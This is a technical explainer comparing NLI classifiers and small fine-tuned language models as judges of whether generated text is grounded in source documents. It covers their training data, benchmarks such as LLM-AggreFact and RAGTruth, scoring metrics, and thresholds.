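# NLI classifiers and fine-tuned small language models as entailment judges for checking whether generated text is grounded

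## What is a grounding check, and what are the two kinds of judge?

A grounding check tests whether a source document supports a statement, called the claim, that a language model has written. The source document is the text the model should have relied on, such as an article it summarized or a passage retrieved to help it answer a question. The verdict is either supported or unsupported. Language models sometimes add details that their source documents do not contain, or distort details that they do contain, and researchers commonly call these errors hallucinations.

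People can make this check by hand, but a system that produces a lot of text needs an automatic judge. Two inexpensive kinds are widely used. One is the natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a compact model that takes two texts and outputs probabilities for how they relate. The other is a small generative language model, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that has been fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task.

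*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed the usual definition of support, in which a source P supports a statement s if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". A source document adapted from the paper's running example, about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, might read: "George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His first solo album, Wonderwall Music, appeared in November 1968." Applying the definition to three claims gives the following results.

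| Claim | NLI label | Verdict | True in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison was 25 when his first solo album appeared. | entailment | supported | yes |
| Harrison's first solo album appeared in 1970. | contradiction | unsupported | no |
| Harrison was born in Liverpool. | neutral | unsupported | yes |

The document doesn't state Harrison's age in 1968, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, and the definition allows such inferences. The definition also requires a claim to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" doesn't make sense on its own until someone specifies who "he" is and when he was that age.

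The middle column comes from natural language inference, an older task in which a model labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means that the two conflict, and neutral means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. In a grounding check, the source document is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the three labels to two verdicts by mapping entailment to supported and both contradiction and neutral to unsupported. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small judges of the same name, applies the same mapping to its training data and drops the separate contradiction class because contradictions are rare in its test data. The verdict "unsupported" therefore doesn't distinguish the claim about 1970, which an editor would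 correct, from the one about Liverpool, for which an editor might only look for a second source.

### Support and truth

A claim that Harrison was born in Manchester would get the same label as the one about Liverpool, since the document mentions neither city. If the document had misprinted the album's date, a claim that repeated the misprint would count as supported. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

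*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness, which is the grounding criterion, from factual correctness. In its notation, R ⊨ c means that a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or a specific claim that is false. A bare correct answer passes both criteria, while a wrong answer, or a correct answer with a false detail attached, fails both. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails only on faithfulness.

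How much the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness matters depends on what the checker is for. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. For most pairings of judge and answering model, a prompt about factual correctness agreed better with the human labels than a prompt about faithfulness, and it reduced the excess of false alarms. A judge can therefore perform a grounding check correctly and still look inaccurate on a test of truth. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right target when a model answers from documents or summarizes them.

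Content that is true but absent from the source is common enough to affect results. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 machine-written news summaries. They found that 15.5% of the items were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm online. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and its summary added his first name and his title, European Commission President. Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can help a reader.

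*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the stricter standard to systems that answer from documents. Its annotators marked details missing from the source document as hallucinated even if they might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when the document doesn't mention payment. Niu and colleagues reason that language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and that systems that answer from documents are usually told not to state facts without a reference. Unsupported details that might be true also have an extra tag, so users with a looser standard can exclude them.

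NLI classifiers seem to measure whether the source supports a text more than whether the text is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that an early classifier's entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with human ratings of faithfulness to the article and 0.264 with human ratings of factual accuracy. Neither correlation is high, and the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than whole articles.

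### An encoder and a generative model

An encoder is a neural network that converts text into numerical representations without generating text. To use one as a judge, a developer joins the source document and the claim into a single input and adds a final layer that turns the network's output into label probabilities. An NLI classifier built on an encoder such as DeBERTa is trained on labelled collections such as MNLI, FEVER and ANLI, and outputs three label probabilities. A specialized encoder is trained further on data made for grounding checks and typically outputs one score for "supported". Examples are AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, and the DeBERTa version of FactCG, with 435 million. Both kinds of encoder produce their output in one pass through the network. As Lei and colleagues describe it, the verdict is "supported" if the score, which is between 0 and 1, reaches a chosen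 threshold.

Encoders are still in use. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun and Semmar, 2026) splits a generated text into small claims and uses a compact encoder to check each claim against passages of several sizes from the source document. The method flags the whole text if the encoder confidently labels even one claim as contradicted.

A generative model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input is a prompt containing the source document, the claim, and the question of whether the document supports the claim. The verdict is either the answer the model writes or the probability it assigns to a word such as "Yes". Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later and larger member of the MiniCheck family, is a generative judge. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained another, with 8 billion parameters, to write out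 its reasoning and an explanation before the verdict. Users can read this output, but generating it takes more computation than producing only a label.

Flan-T5 does not fit neatly into either category. It is an encoder-decoder, so one half of the network encodes the whole input and the other half generates an output from that encoding. MiniCheck-FT5, the Flan-T5 version in the MiniCheck family, generates "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported, and its score is the probability of "1". FactCG's version does the same with "Yes" and "No". Flan-T5 therefore works as a generative judge, but at 770 million parameters MiniCheck-FT5 is close in size to the encoders and about a tenth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge. If it beats a DeBERTa model, the reason may be the decoder or just the extra parameters, and the result is poor evidence of how a much larger generative judge would perform.

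### Where the checks run, and how many there are

Grounding checks are most commonly used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Retrieval reduces errors, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes that it does not stop a model from writing things the passages do not support. A judge can block such an answer or help to pick a better one. Niu and colleagues tried the second use with a fine-tuned detector of 13 billion parameters, slightly above the size range of the small judges. When they chose at random between the answers of two weak models, 52.4% of the chosen answers contained unsupported content. The share fell to 41.1% when they chose the answer with fewer flagged spans, and to 19.3% when they accepted only answers with no flags, though this last rule left 122 of the 450 test cases without an acceptable answer.

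People also use judges to compare language models. Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems, has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023 using its own detector, HHEM. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara later added a ranking based on a larger language model with human-labelled examples because existing detectors have limitations.

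A third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and is adjusted according to a numerical reward for each one. A grounding judge can supply part of that reward. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, consider large models impractical for this because there are so many answers to score. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) avoids the problem by training a smaller model to reproduce a large one's judgments, then using the smaller model to reward an agent that searches for information.

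Cost matters in all these settings because one response needs many checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, and a checker compares every fact with 5 documents, so one biography needs 130 to 205 checks. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. A system could stop at the first such document, but an unsupported fact always takes all five checks. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that verifying a response with GPT-4, a leading model of its day, could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. Methods that compare several sampled responses instead of consulting a document also need extra computation. According to *Grounding Probes*, one of these methods, semantic entropy, takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a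 single response.

### The test sets

Most comparisons of these judges use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced. It combines earlier datasets in one format, with each example containing a source document, a claim, and a human label of supported or unsupported. The ten original datasets together have about 13,000 test claims.

| Dataset | What the claims are | Test claims | Unsupported |
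|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | very short news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | sentences from summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | sentences from summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements, with the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | steps in a model's written reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
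| ClaimVerify | sentences from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | sentences from long answers | 1,911 | 41% |

Each claim is usually one sentence, but FactCheck-GPT's claims are single facts, and AggreFact-CNN's average 58 words, so they tend to run to several sentences. The labels come from the original projects, which each used their own annotators (linguists, for the two TofuEval sets) and labeling scheme. The benchmark counts middle categories such as "partially supported" as unsupported. The headline result is an unweighted average over datasets, so the 358 claims in WiCE together count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA.

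*MiniCheck* leaves two datasets out of its benchmark because their errors came from models instructed to make mistakes, and such errors are unnatural. It also leaves out FActScore, the source of the biographies above. FActScore's annotators could consult different articles from the ones a judge would see, so a label may be factually correct even if the judge's document doesn't support it.

RAGTruth, the dataset from Niu and colleagues, was added as the eleventh part after the first release. It originally held 17,790 responses, produced by giving the same 2,965 inputs to six language models from 2023. The tasks were answering questions, describing businesses from structured data, and summarizing news. Two annotators from a professional vendor, with degrees in English, communications or related fields, labelled each response separately, and responses on which they differed considerably got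 a third review. The annotators marked the exact span of every hallucination and sorted it into one of four types, based on whether it contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle. For example, one model gave weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures. The source passage gives those weeks as the period in which to do the scan, but gives weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures.

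The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans. Overall, 43.1% of responses contain at least one marked span, ranging from about 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B. A score "on RAGTruth" can refer to spans, whole responses or the separate claims in LLM-AggreFact, and scores for different units are not comparable. Seo and colleagues found mislabelled and ambiguous cases across these datasets and made a cleaned selection, which some later studies use instead.

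### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 claims, of which 80 are in fact supported:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 64 | 16 |
| 20 unsupported claims | 4 | 16 |

If 80 out of 100 claims are grounded, a judge that accepts every claim is right 80 times, as often as a judge that checks each claim and gets 20 wrong. Studies of grounding checks therefore rarely rely on plain accuracy.

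Balanced accuracy, the main measure in *MiniCheck*, is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Here that is the average of 64/80 and 16/20, or 80%. The judge that accepts every claim gets 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Macro-F1, which Seo and colleagues and Si and colleagues use, is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. F1 combines precision (the share of claims given a verdict that deserved it) with recall (the share of claims deserving the verdict that received it). It equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of claims correctly given the verdict and E is the number that either received it wrongly or should have received it but didn't. For "supported", F1 is 128/148, or 86.5%. For "unsupported", it is 32/52, or 61.5%, because half of the 32 claims the judge rejected were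 in fact supported. Macro-F1 is therefore 74%, against 44% for the judge that accepts everything.

The judge's balanced accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is 74%. If the same judge were tested on 50 claims of each kind and were equally reliable on both, its macro-F1 would rise to 80% and its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%.

AUROC uses the judge's scores instead of its verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen supported one, so random guessing gives 50%. The 100 claims form 1,600 such pairs, and a judge that orders 1,360 of them correctly has an AUROC of 85%. AUROC can't be calculated from the table of counts, which doesn't show how the scores rank within each cell. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, a risk signal taken from a model's internal attention weights had an AUROC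 of 76.7% with one model and 58.6% with another. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a judge can rank claims well and still give poor verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 if most of its scores fall on one side of it.

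## How does an NLI classifier decide whether a passage supports a claim?

Many widely used NLI classifiers rely on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder from Microsoft. The encoder lets the classifier compare the passage with the claim, but what counts as entailment depends on the labelled pairs used in training. People wrote most of those pairs for general research on language understanding, not for grounding checks.

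### From two texts to three probabilities

A tokenizer first splits the premise and hypothesis into tokens and joins them in that order into one sequence, with a start token at the beginning and a separator token after each text. The sample input in Microsoft's *moritzlaurer-deberta-v3-base-mnli-fever-docnli-ling-2c*, a catalogue page for one such classifier, joins a premise about a disappointing movie to the hypothesis "The movie was good." The order matters because entailment runs in one direction. "Harrison released a solo album in 1968" entails "Harrison released a solo album", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one.

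The network represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of DeBERTa-v3 and 1,024 in the large version. It revises these vectors in 12 layers (base) or 24 layers (large). In each layer, a calculation called attention gives every pair of tokens a weight, and each token's new vector mixes in information from the other tokens according to those weights. Because the passage and the claim are in the same sequence, tokens in the claim can draw directly on tokens in the passage. For the claim that Harrison was 25 when his first solo album appeared, the vector for "25" can take in information from "1943" and "1968" in the passage.

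Older encoders such as BERT add a token's position to its content at the start, so one vector carries both. DeBERTa keeps them separate. Leaving out scaling and some learned matrices, its attention score for tokens i and j is:

c_i · c_j + c_i · p_ij + c_j · p_ji

Here c_i and c_j represent the content of the two tokens, and p_ij and p_ji represent their positions relative to each other. The score therefore depends on how the two words relate and how much their relative position matters for those particular words. Position matters because sentences like "The bank sued the company" and "The company sued the bank" contain the same words but make different claims. Other encoders can learn word order too, but DeBERTa explicitly includes relative position in every comparison.

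After the last layer, the classifier takes the vector of the start token, which by then contains information from the whole input, and passes it through one more small layer to get a "pooled" vector. It multiplies the pooled vector by three sets of learned weights, one per label, to get three scores called logits. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) describes the same steps, from token pair to logits to probabilities, for a multilingual DeBERTa classifier.

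Suppose the logits for the claim about Harrison's age are 3, 1 and −1 (invented numbers):

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | −1 | |
| e to the power of the logit | 20.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 23.17 |
| Probability | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 100% |

Only the gaps between logits affect the result. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

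A developer still needs a rule for turning the probabilities into a verdict. One rule accepts the claim if entailment is the most probable label, and another accepts it if entailment reaches a threshold such as 50%. Both rules accept this claim, but they can disagree on others. Logits of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 give probabilities of 44.7%, 40.4% and 14.9%, so entailment is the most probable label but falls short of 50%. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't ensure that they are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a score of 86.7% are right 86.7% of the time.

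### The three training sets

| Dataset | Training pairs | Typical premise |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,702 | one sentence, 22 words on average |
| FEVER, in its NLI form | 208,346 | retrieved Wikipedia sentences, up to about 6,900 characters |
| ANLI | 162,865 | a short passage, 250 to 600 characters in the first round |

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, created MNLI by showing paid workers a sentence and asking them to write three more: one definitely correct given the original, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. These were labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. The original sentences come from ten kinds of text, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, though only five kinds are in the training set. A classifier trained on MNLI therefore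 sees the three labels across many styles of English, but nearly always with a single sentence as evidence. When four more workers labelled each test pair, all five labels matched for only 58.2% of the pairs.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 short claims about Wikipedia topics (Thorne et al., 2018). Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping in a different person or place. Separately, annotators who couldn't see the original sentence searched Wikipedia introductions for evidence and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". About 17% of the claims need evidence from more than one sentence.

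FEVER records no evidence for claims marked "not enough info", so it needed some changes before it could train an NLI classifier. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) paired the claims with retrieved text. The three FEVER labels became entailment, contradiction and neutral, according to the Hugging Face page for its copy of the dataset, *nli fever*. One pair has the claim that the actor Nikolaj Coster-Waldau worked with the Fox Broadcasting Company, and its evidence combines a description of Fox with sentences about his roles in a Fox series and a Fox film. Of the three training sets, this one is probably the closest to a grounding check on retrieved passages, because the evidence can be long and partly irrelevant. The Hugging Face copy puts the claim in the "premise" column and the evidence in the "hypothesis" column, so a developer who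 relied on the column names would train the classifier with its inputs reversed.

### ANLI's adversarial rounds

Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) designed ANLI to contain pairs that existing models got wrong. A writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis meant to make a model choose a different label. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. When the model made a mistake, two other people checked whether the writer's label was correct, and a third settled any disagreement. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

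| Round | Model to fool | What the model was trained on | Passages | Training pairs | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | the above, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models | the above and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 100,459 | 8.6% |

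SNLI is an older dataset whose premises are photo captions. RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because the passages were more varied, but it fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. The test set contains only hypotheses confirmed to have fooled the model, while the training set also includes unchecked hypotheses that failed to fool it.

In one example, the passage says that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model chose entailment, although half of the hypothesis conflicts with the passage. Partly supported claims like this are common in grounding checks. Arithmetic was also a common way to fool the models. In a sample from round 1, 38% of examples involved numbers, mostly dates and ages. Training on ANLI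 therefore gives a classifier some practice at inferences like the one about Harrison's age.

Adding FEVER and ANLI to the SNLI and MNLI training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI from 47.6% to 73.8% in round 1, from 25.4% to 48.9% in round 2, and from 22.1% to 44.4% in round 3. The starting scores for rounds 2 and 3 are below the 33% expected from guessing because the test pairs are ones that RoBERTa models had already failed. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, so the extra training made the model more robust without making it worse on ordinary pairs.

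### Public checkpoints, and three standards of entailment

One widely used checkpoint, a downloadable set of trained weights, is Moritz Laurer's DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli, which was trained on all three datasets. Its description, reproduced on CNB's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli*, gives 763,913 training pairs. This is the sum of the three training sets above, so just over half of the pairs come from MNLI. The description recommends a larger version for the best accuracy. According to PromptLayer's *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli*, that version has 435 million parameters and 885,242 training pairs, with the additional pairs coming from two more NLI datasets, LingNLI and WANLI.

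The datasets used to train these checkpoints differ in how much outside knowledge an inference may use. MNLI's instructions told writers to use what they knew about the world. FEVER's guidelines told annotators to leave such knowledge out. Under those guidelines, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute "Shakira is Canadian", since she could hold both nationalities. In ANLI, about 58% of the sampled examples depend on outside facts or reasoning beyond the text. One ANLI passage describes the 1978 film Toolbox Murders and its 2004 remake. The claim "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" is labeled entailment because the writer was working in 2019. A grounding check should reject that claim, since the passage doesn't give the current year.

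### Why the training transfers imperfectly

Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering* that classifiers trained on MNLI, which has short premises, are poorly suited to passages with several sentences and contrasting opinions. They also checked an NLI classifier on 100 generated answers, and it agreed with human judges on 90. Accepting every answer would have matched the judges just as often, because they considered 90 of the answers supported. The classifier accepted 94 answers. These figures imply that it rejected only 3 of the 10 unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 63%, although ten unsupported answers are too few for a precise estimate.

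A classifier can also learn to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Writers asked for a false sentence tend to use certain words, such as "not" or "never", and researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. Nie and colleagues measured them by training RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI with every premise removed. The model labeled 62% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 36% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier that relied on such cues would give a claim the same label whatever the source document contained. High accuracy on MNLI is therefore weak evidence that a classifier carefully compares the hypothesis with the premise, although the result doesn't prove that a classifier with access to the premise uses this shortcut.

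ANLI reduces, but does not eliminate, models' ability to guess labels from the hypothesis alone. A model trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses did no better than chance on ANLI. But when the training data included ANLI's own hypotheses, a model that never saw the premises scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, about two points below the model that also saw the premises. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test pairs were too hard for the best models of the time.

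The neutral label causes a different kind of error. MNLI reserves entailment for hypotheses that must be true whenever the premise is, so it labels many reasonable inferences neutral. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, though one of the four people who checked it chose entailment. Someone checking a summary might accept a loose paraphrase or mild inference that a classifier trained on such pairs would label neutral, which counts as unsupported.

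*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) shows how often a classifier can return neutral. Four language models answered 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh, and the classifier bart-large-mnli compared each response with the passage behind the question. It labelled 246 of the 400 response sentences (61.5%) neutral, 131 (32.8%) contradiction and 23 (5.8%) entailment. A grounding check that counted only entailment as support would mark 94% of them unsupported.

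No human labelled the same pairs, so these figures don't give the classifier's error rate. Hasan doesn't say that the language models saw the passages when they answered, so many responses may really have contained information that the passages lacked. Hasan attributes the neutral labels to the models' hedged style of writing. Another possible cause is that the classifier was trained mostly on single sentences but was used to judge whole passages. Hasan also planned a comparison with scores from language model judges, but the scores in the reported run were synthetic, so they can't help decide between these explanations.

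### Tests on human-labelled grounding data

Few studies seem to have tested the MNLI-FEVER-ANLI checkpoints directly against human grounding labels. The most useful is *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, in which Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) tested Laurer's large DeBERTa classifier on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases from the TRUE benchmark. They left out TRUE's fact-checking datasets because the classifier had trained on parts of them. The classifier's average AUROC was 79.8%, ranging from 72.8% on one set of news summaries to 87.8% on paraphrases. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI averaged 81.5%, only 1.7 points higher with about 30 times as many parameters.

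The same test confirms the problem with the neutral label. The classifier gave about 2,700 faithful texts an entailment probability near zero, and it labelled nearly all of them neutral. A threshold of 50% would reject all 2,700 or so, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 9,800 faithful texts in the nine datasets, according to the label counts in *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024). The contradiction label was much more reliable, since nearly all the texts that received it were unfaithful.

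Steen and colleagues therefore scored each text by its entailment probability minus its contradiction probability. In the Harrison example, this gives 86.7% − 1.6% = 85.1%. A text labelled neutral scores near zero and a contradicted one near −100%, whereas both would score near zero on entailment probability alone. The change raised average AUROC by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUROC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On summaries, the effect ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points.

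Dialogue is unusual because people add remarks that need no source. For example, one reply repeats a fact about American pancakes from its source and adds that the speaker loves them. Human annotators labeled the reply faithful, but the source doesn't strictly entail it because the source doesn't mention the speaker's tastes. Steen and colleagues added such phrases to ANLI pairs without changing the labels, then trained the classifier further on those pairs. They also ran it 15 times per text with random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the results. With all three changes, average AUROC reached 83.2%, higher than the 11-billion-parameter model's. Some of the original classifier's weakness therefore came from how the researchers used its output and from mismatched training data, not from the encoder's size.

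LLM-AggreFact contains newer text, but the original comparison in *MiniCheck* doesn't include these DeBERTa checkpoints. The closest models it includes are two T5 models trained only on NLI data. The one with 770 million parameters had an average balanced accuracy of 61.4%, and the one with 11 billion had 61.0%. *MiniCheck* argues that MNLI and ANLI lack examples as complex as real grounding checks, where one claim can contain several facts and the evidence can be spread over several sentences. The scores fit that argument, since the much larger model did no better, but they are only indirect evidence about DeBERTa because T5 has a different architecture.

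### Provenance, a checker made from compact models

Sankararaman and colleagues built Provenance, a system with about 300 million parameters in total, to check answers from retrieval systems. One encoder scores how relevant each piece of retrieved text is to the user's question, and the system keeps the best pieces. It then rewrites the question and answer as a single claim, "The answer to question … is …", so that a short answer such as "six" makes sense on its own. A second encoder scores how well each piece supports the claim, and the system combines the scores.

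The second encoder is Vectara's hallucination detector, though Sankararaman and colleagues describe it as an NLI model. According to *Lookback Lens* (2024), the detector is a DeBERTa-v3-base model trained further on two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and a paraphrase dataset, PAWS. Provenance is therefore evidence about a specialized encoder more than about a plain NLI classifier.

An early version used a plain NLI classifier, a larger DeBERTa model trained on MNLI. Its results depended on the order of the evidence. When the selected sentences were ordered by relevance, its AUROC on FRANK, a set of news summaries, was 45.2%, worse than guessing. Restoring their original order raised it to 72.0%, and a better way of selecting them raised it to 79.0%. The final system reached 89%, but it used a new relevance model as well as Vectara's detector, so the last improvement can't be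 credited to the detector's training alone.

On three of the seven TRUE datasets that Sankararaman and colleagues compare, the final Provenance system had a higher AUROC than the best previously reported methods. It did much worse on HaluBench, a set of 14,900 question-and-answer examples, some about finance and medicine. Its accuracy there was 65.6%, against 85.7% for Lynx, an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, and 83.1% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B without that fine-tuning. Sankararaman and colleagues took the language models' scores from the report that introduced HaluBench and Lynx. The systems differ in more than size, because Provenance split the source documents into single sentences and took the highest score, and some HaluBench answers depend on more than one sentence.

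## How does a small language model judge entailment, and what does fine-tuning change?

A generative model's last layer assigns every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, a probability of coming next. The model has no output reserved for "supported", so a developer has to get the verdict from those probabilities or from the text the model generates.

### Comparing "Yes" and "No"

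In the quicker method, the model doesn't need to write out an answer. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, take the verdict from the first token after the prompt, using only the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose that for the claim about George Harrison's age, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 15%, with the other 25% spread over tokens such as "The". The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%, so a judge with a threshold of 50% accepts the claim. In terms of logits, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(z_No − z_Yes)). This is the softmax function from the previous section with two labels instead of three, so at this last step a small LLM judge works much like an NLI classifier.

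The division can hide how unlikely both labels were. If "Yes" had a probability of 2% and "No" 1%, the score would be 67%, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by ending the prompt partway through an answer in a fixed format that calls for a label next. The labels then usually have nearly all the probability.

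This method needs only one pass through the network, and a developer can adjust the threshold for the score. But it requires access to the token probabilities, which Cattan and colleagues didn't have for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also can't write out intermediate steps, so it has to find the two dates, subtract them and compare the result with the claim before it produces its first token.

### Writing reasoning before the verdict

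The alternative is to let the model write out its reasoning and then a label. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so once the model has written that Harrison was born in February 1943 and that the album appeared in November 1968, it can use those facts in the next step. A person can also check the reasoning for mistakes, but it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, according to *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, IBM's description of a judge released in April 2026.

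Writing takes longer, and a written "Yes" has no score attached. A developer can still get one by waiting until the reasoning is complete and then comparing the label probabilities, as Chegini and colleagues did. They tested Lynx-8B, the fine-tuned hallucination detector mentioned in the previous section, with and without reasoning on HaluBench:

| Lynx-8B on HaluBench | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
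|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the usual threshold | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Hallucinated answers caught when at most 1% of faithful answers are flagged | 35.4% | 46.5% |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate overall but worse at catching errors under a strict limit on false alarms. At the usual threshold, the reasoning version flagged 17.3% of faithful answers. A developer who wants fewer false alarms has to raise the threshold for flagging, which works only if the wrongly flagged answers have less extreme scores than the correctly flagged ones.

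Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores towards 0% or 100%, including the scores of wrong verdicts. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the label probabilities. In one example from a related task, detecting unsafe requests, the model judged a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote about scams the video might encourage. Average scores for false alarms on two grounding datasets also rose during reasoning. Combining the scores from the two modes kept most of the advantages of both. Asking the models to state their confidence worked much worse than using token probabilities, and on several datasets it caught nothing under the 1% limit.

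### How weak are small models without training?

Si and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12 grounding datasets before any fine-tuning and measured a macro-F1 of 56.3%. Random guessing on a balanced test would give about 50%. Seo and colleagues got 67.2% for the same model, using a different prompt and a collection with two more datasets. The score therefore depends on the set-up, but both results are poor.

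Size explains only part of this weakness. In Si and colleagues' test, larger untuned Llama models did better, scoring 70.1% with 70 billion parameters and 75.8% with 405 billion. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 73.3% with 3 billion parameters, 73.9% with 7 billion and 73.1% with 32 billion. The smallest Qwen model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 17 points, so we can't infer much about other untuned models from that Llama result.

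A bad threshold can also make a model look weaker than it is. Cattan and colleagues split summaries, biographies and answers from AI search engines into question-and-answer pairs, each containing one small piece of information, such as "How someone died? from measles". Human annotators labelled whether the source supported each pair. The small LLM judges had some worked examples in their prompts but no training for the task. These are the averages over the three kinds of text:

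| Judge | Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 50% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 70.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 70.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untuned | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million parameters), fine-tuned | 74.9% | 83.8% |

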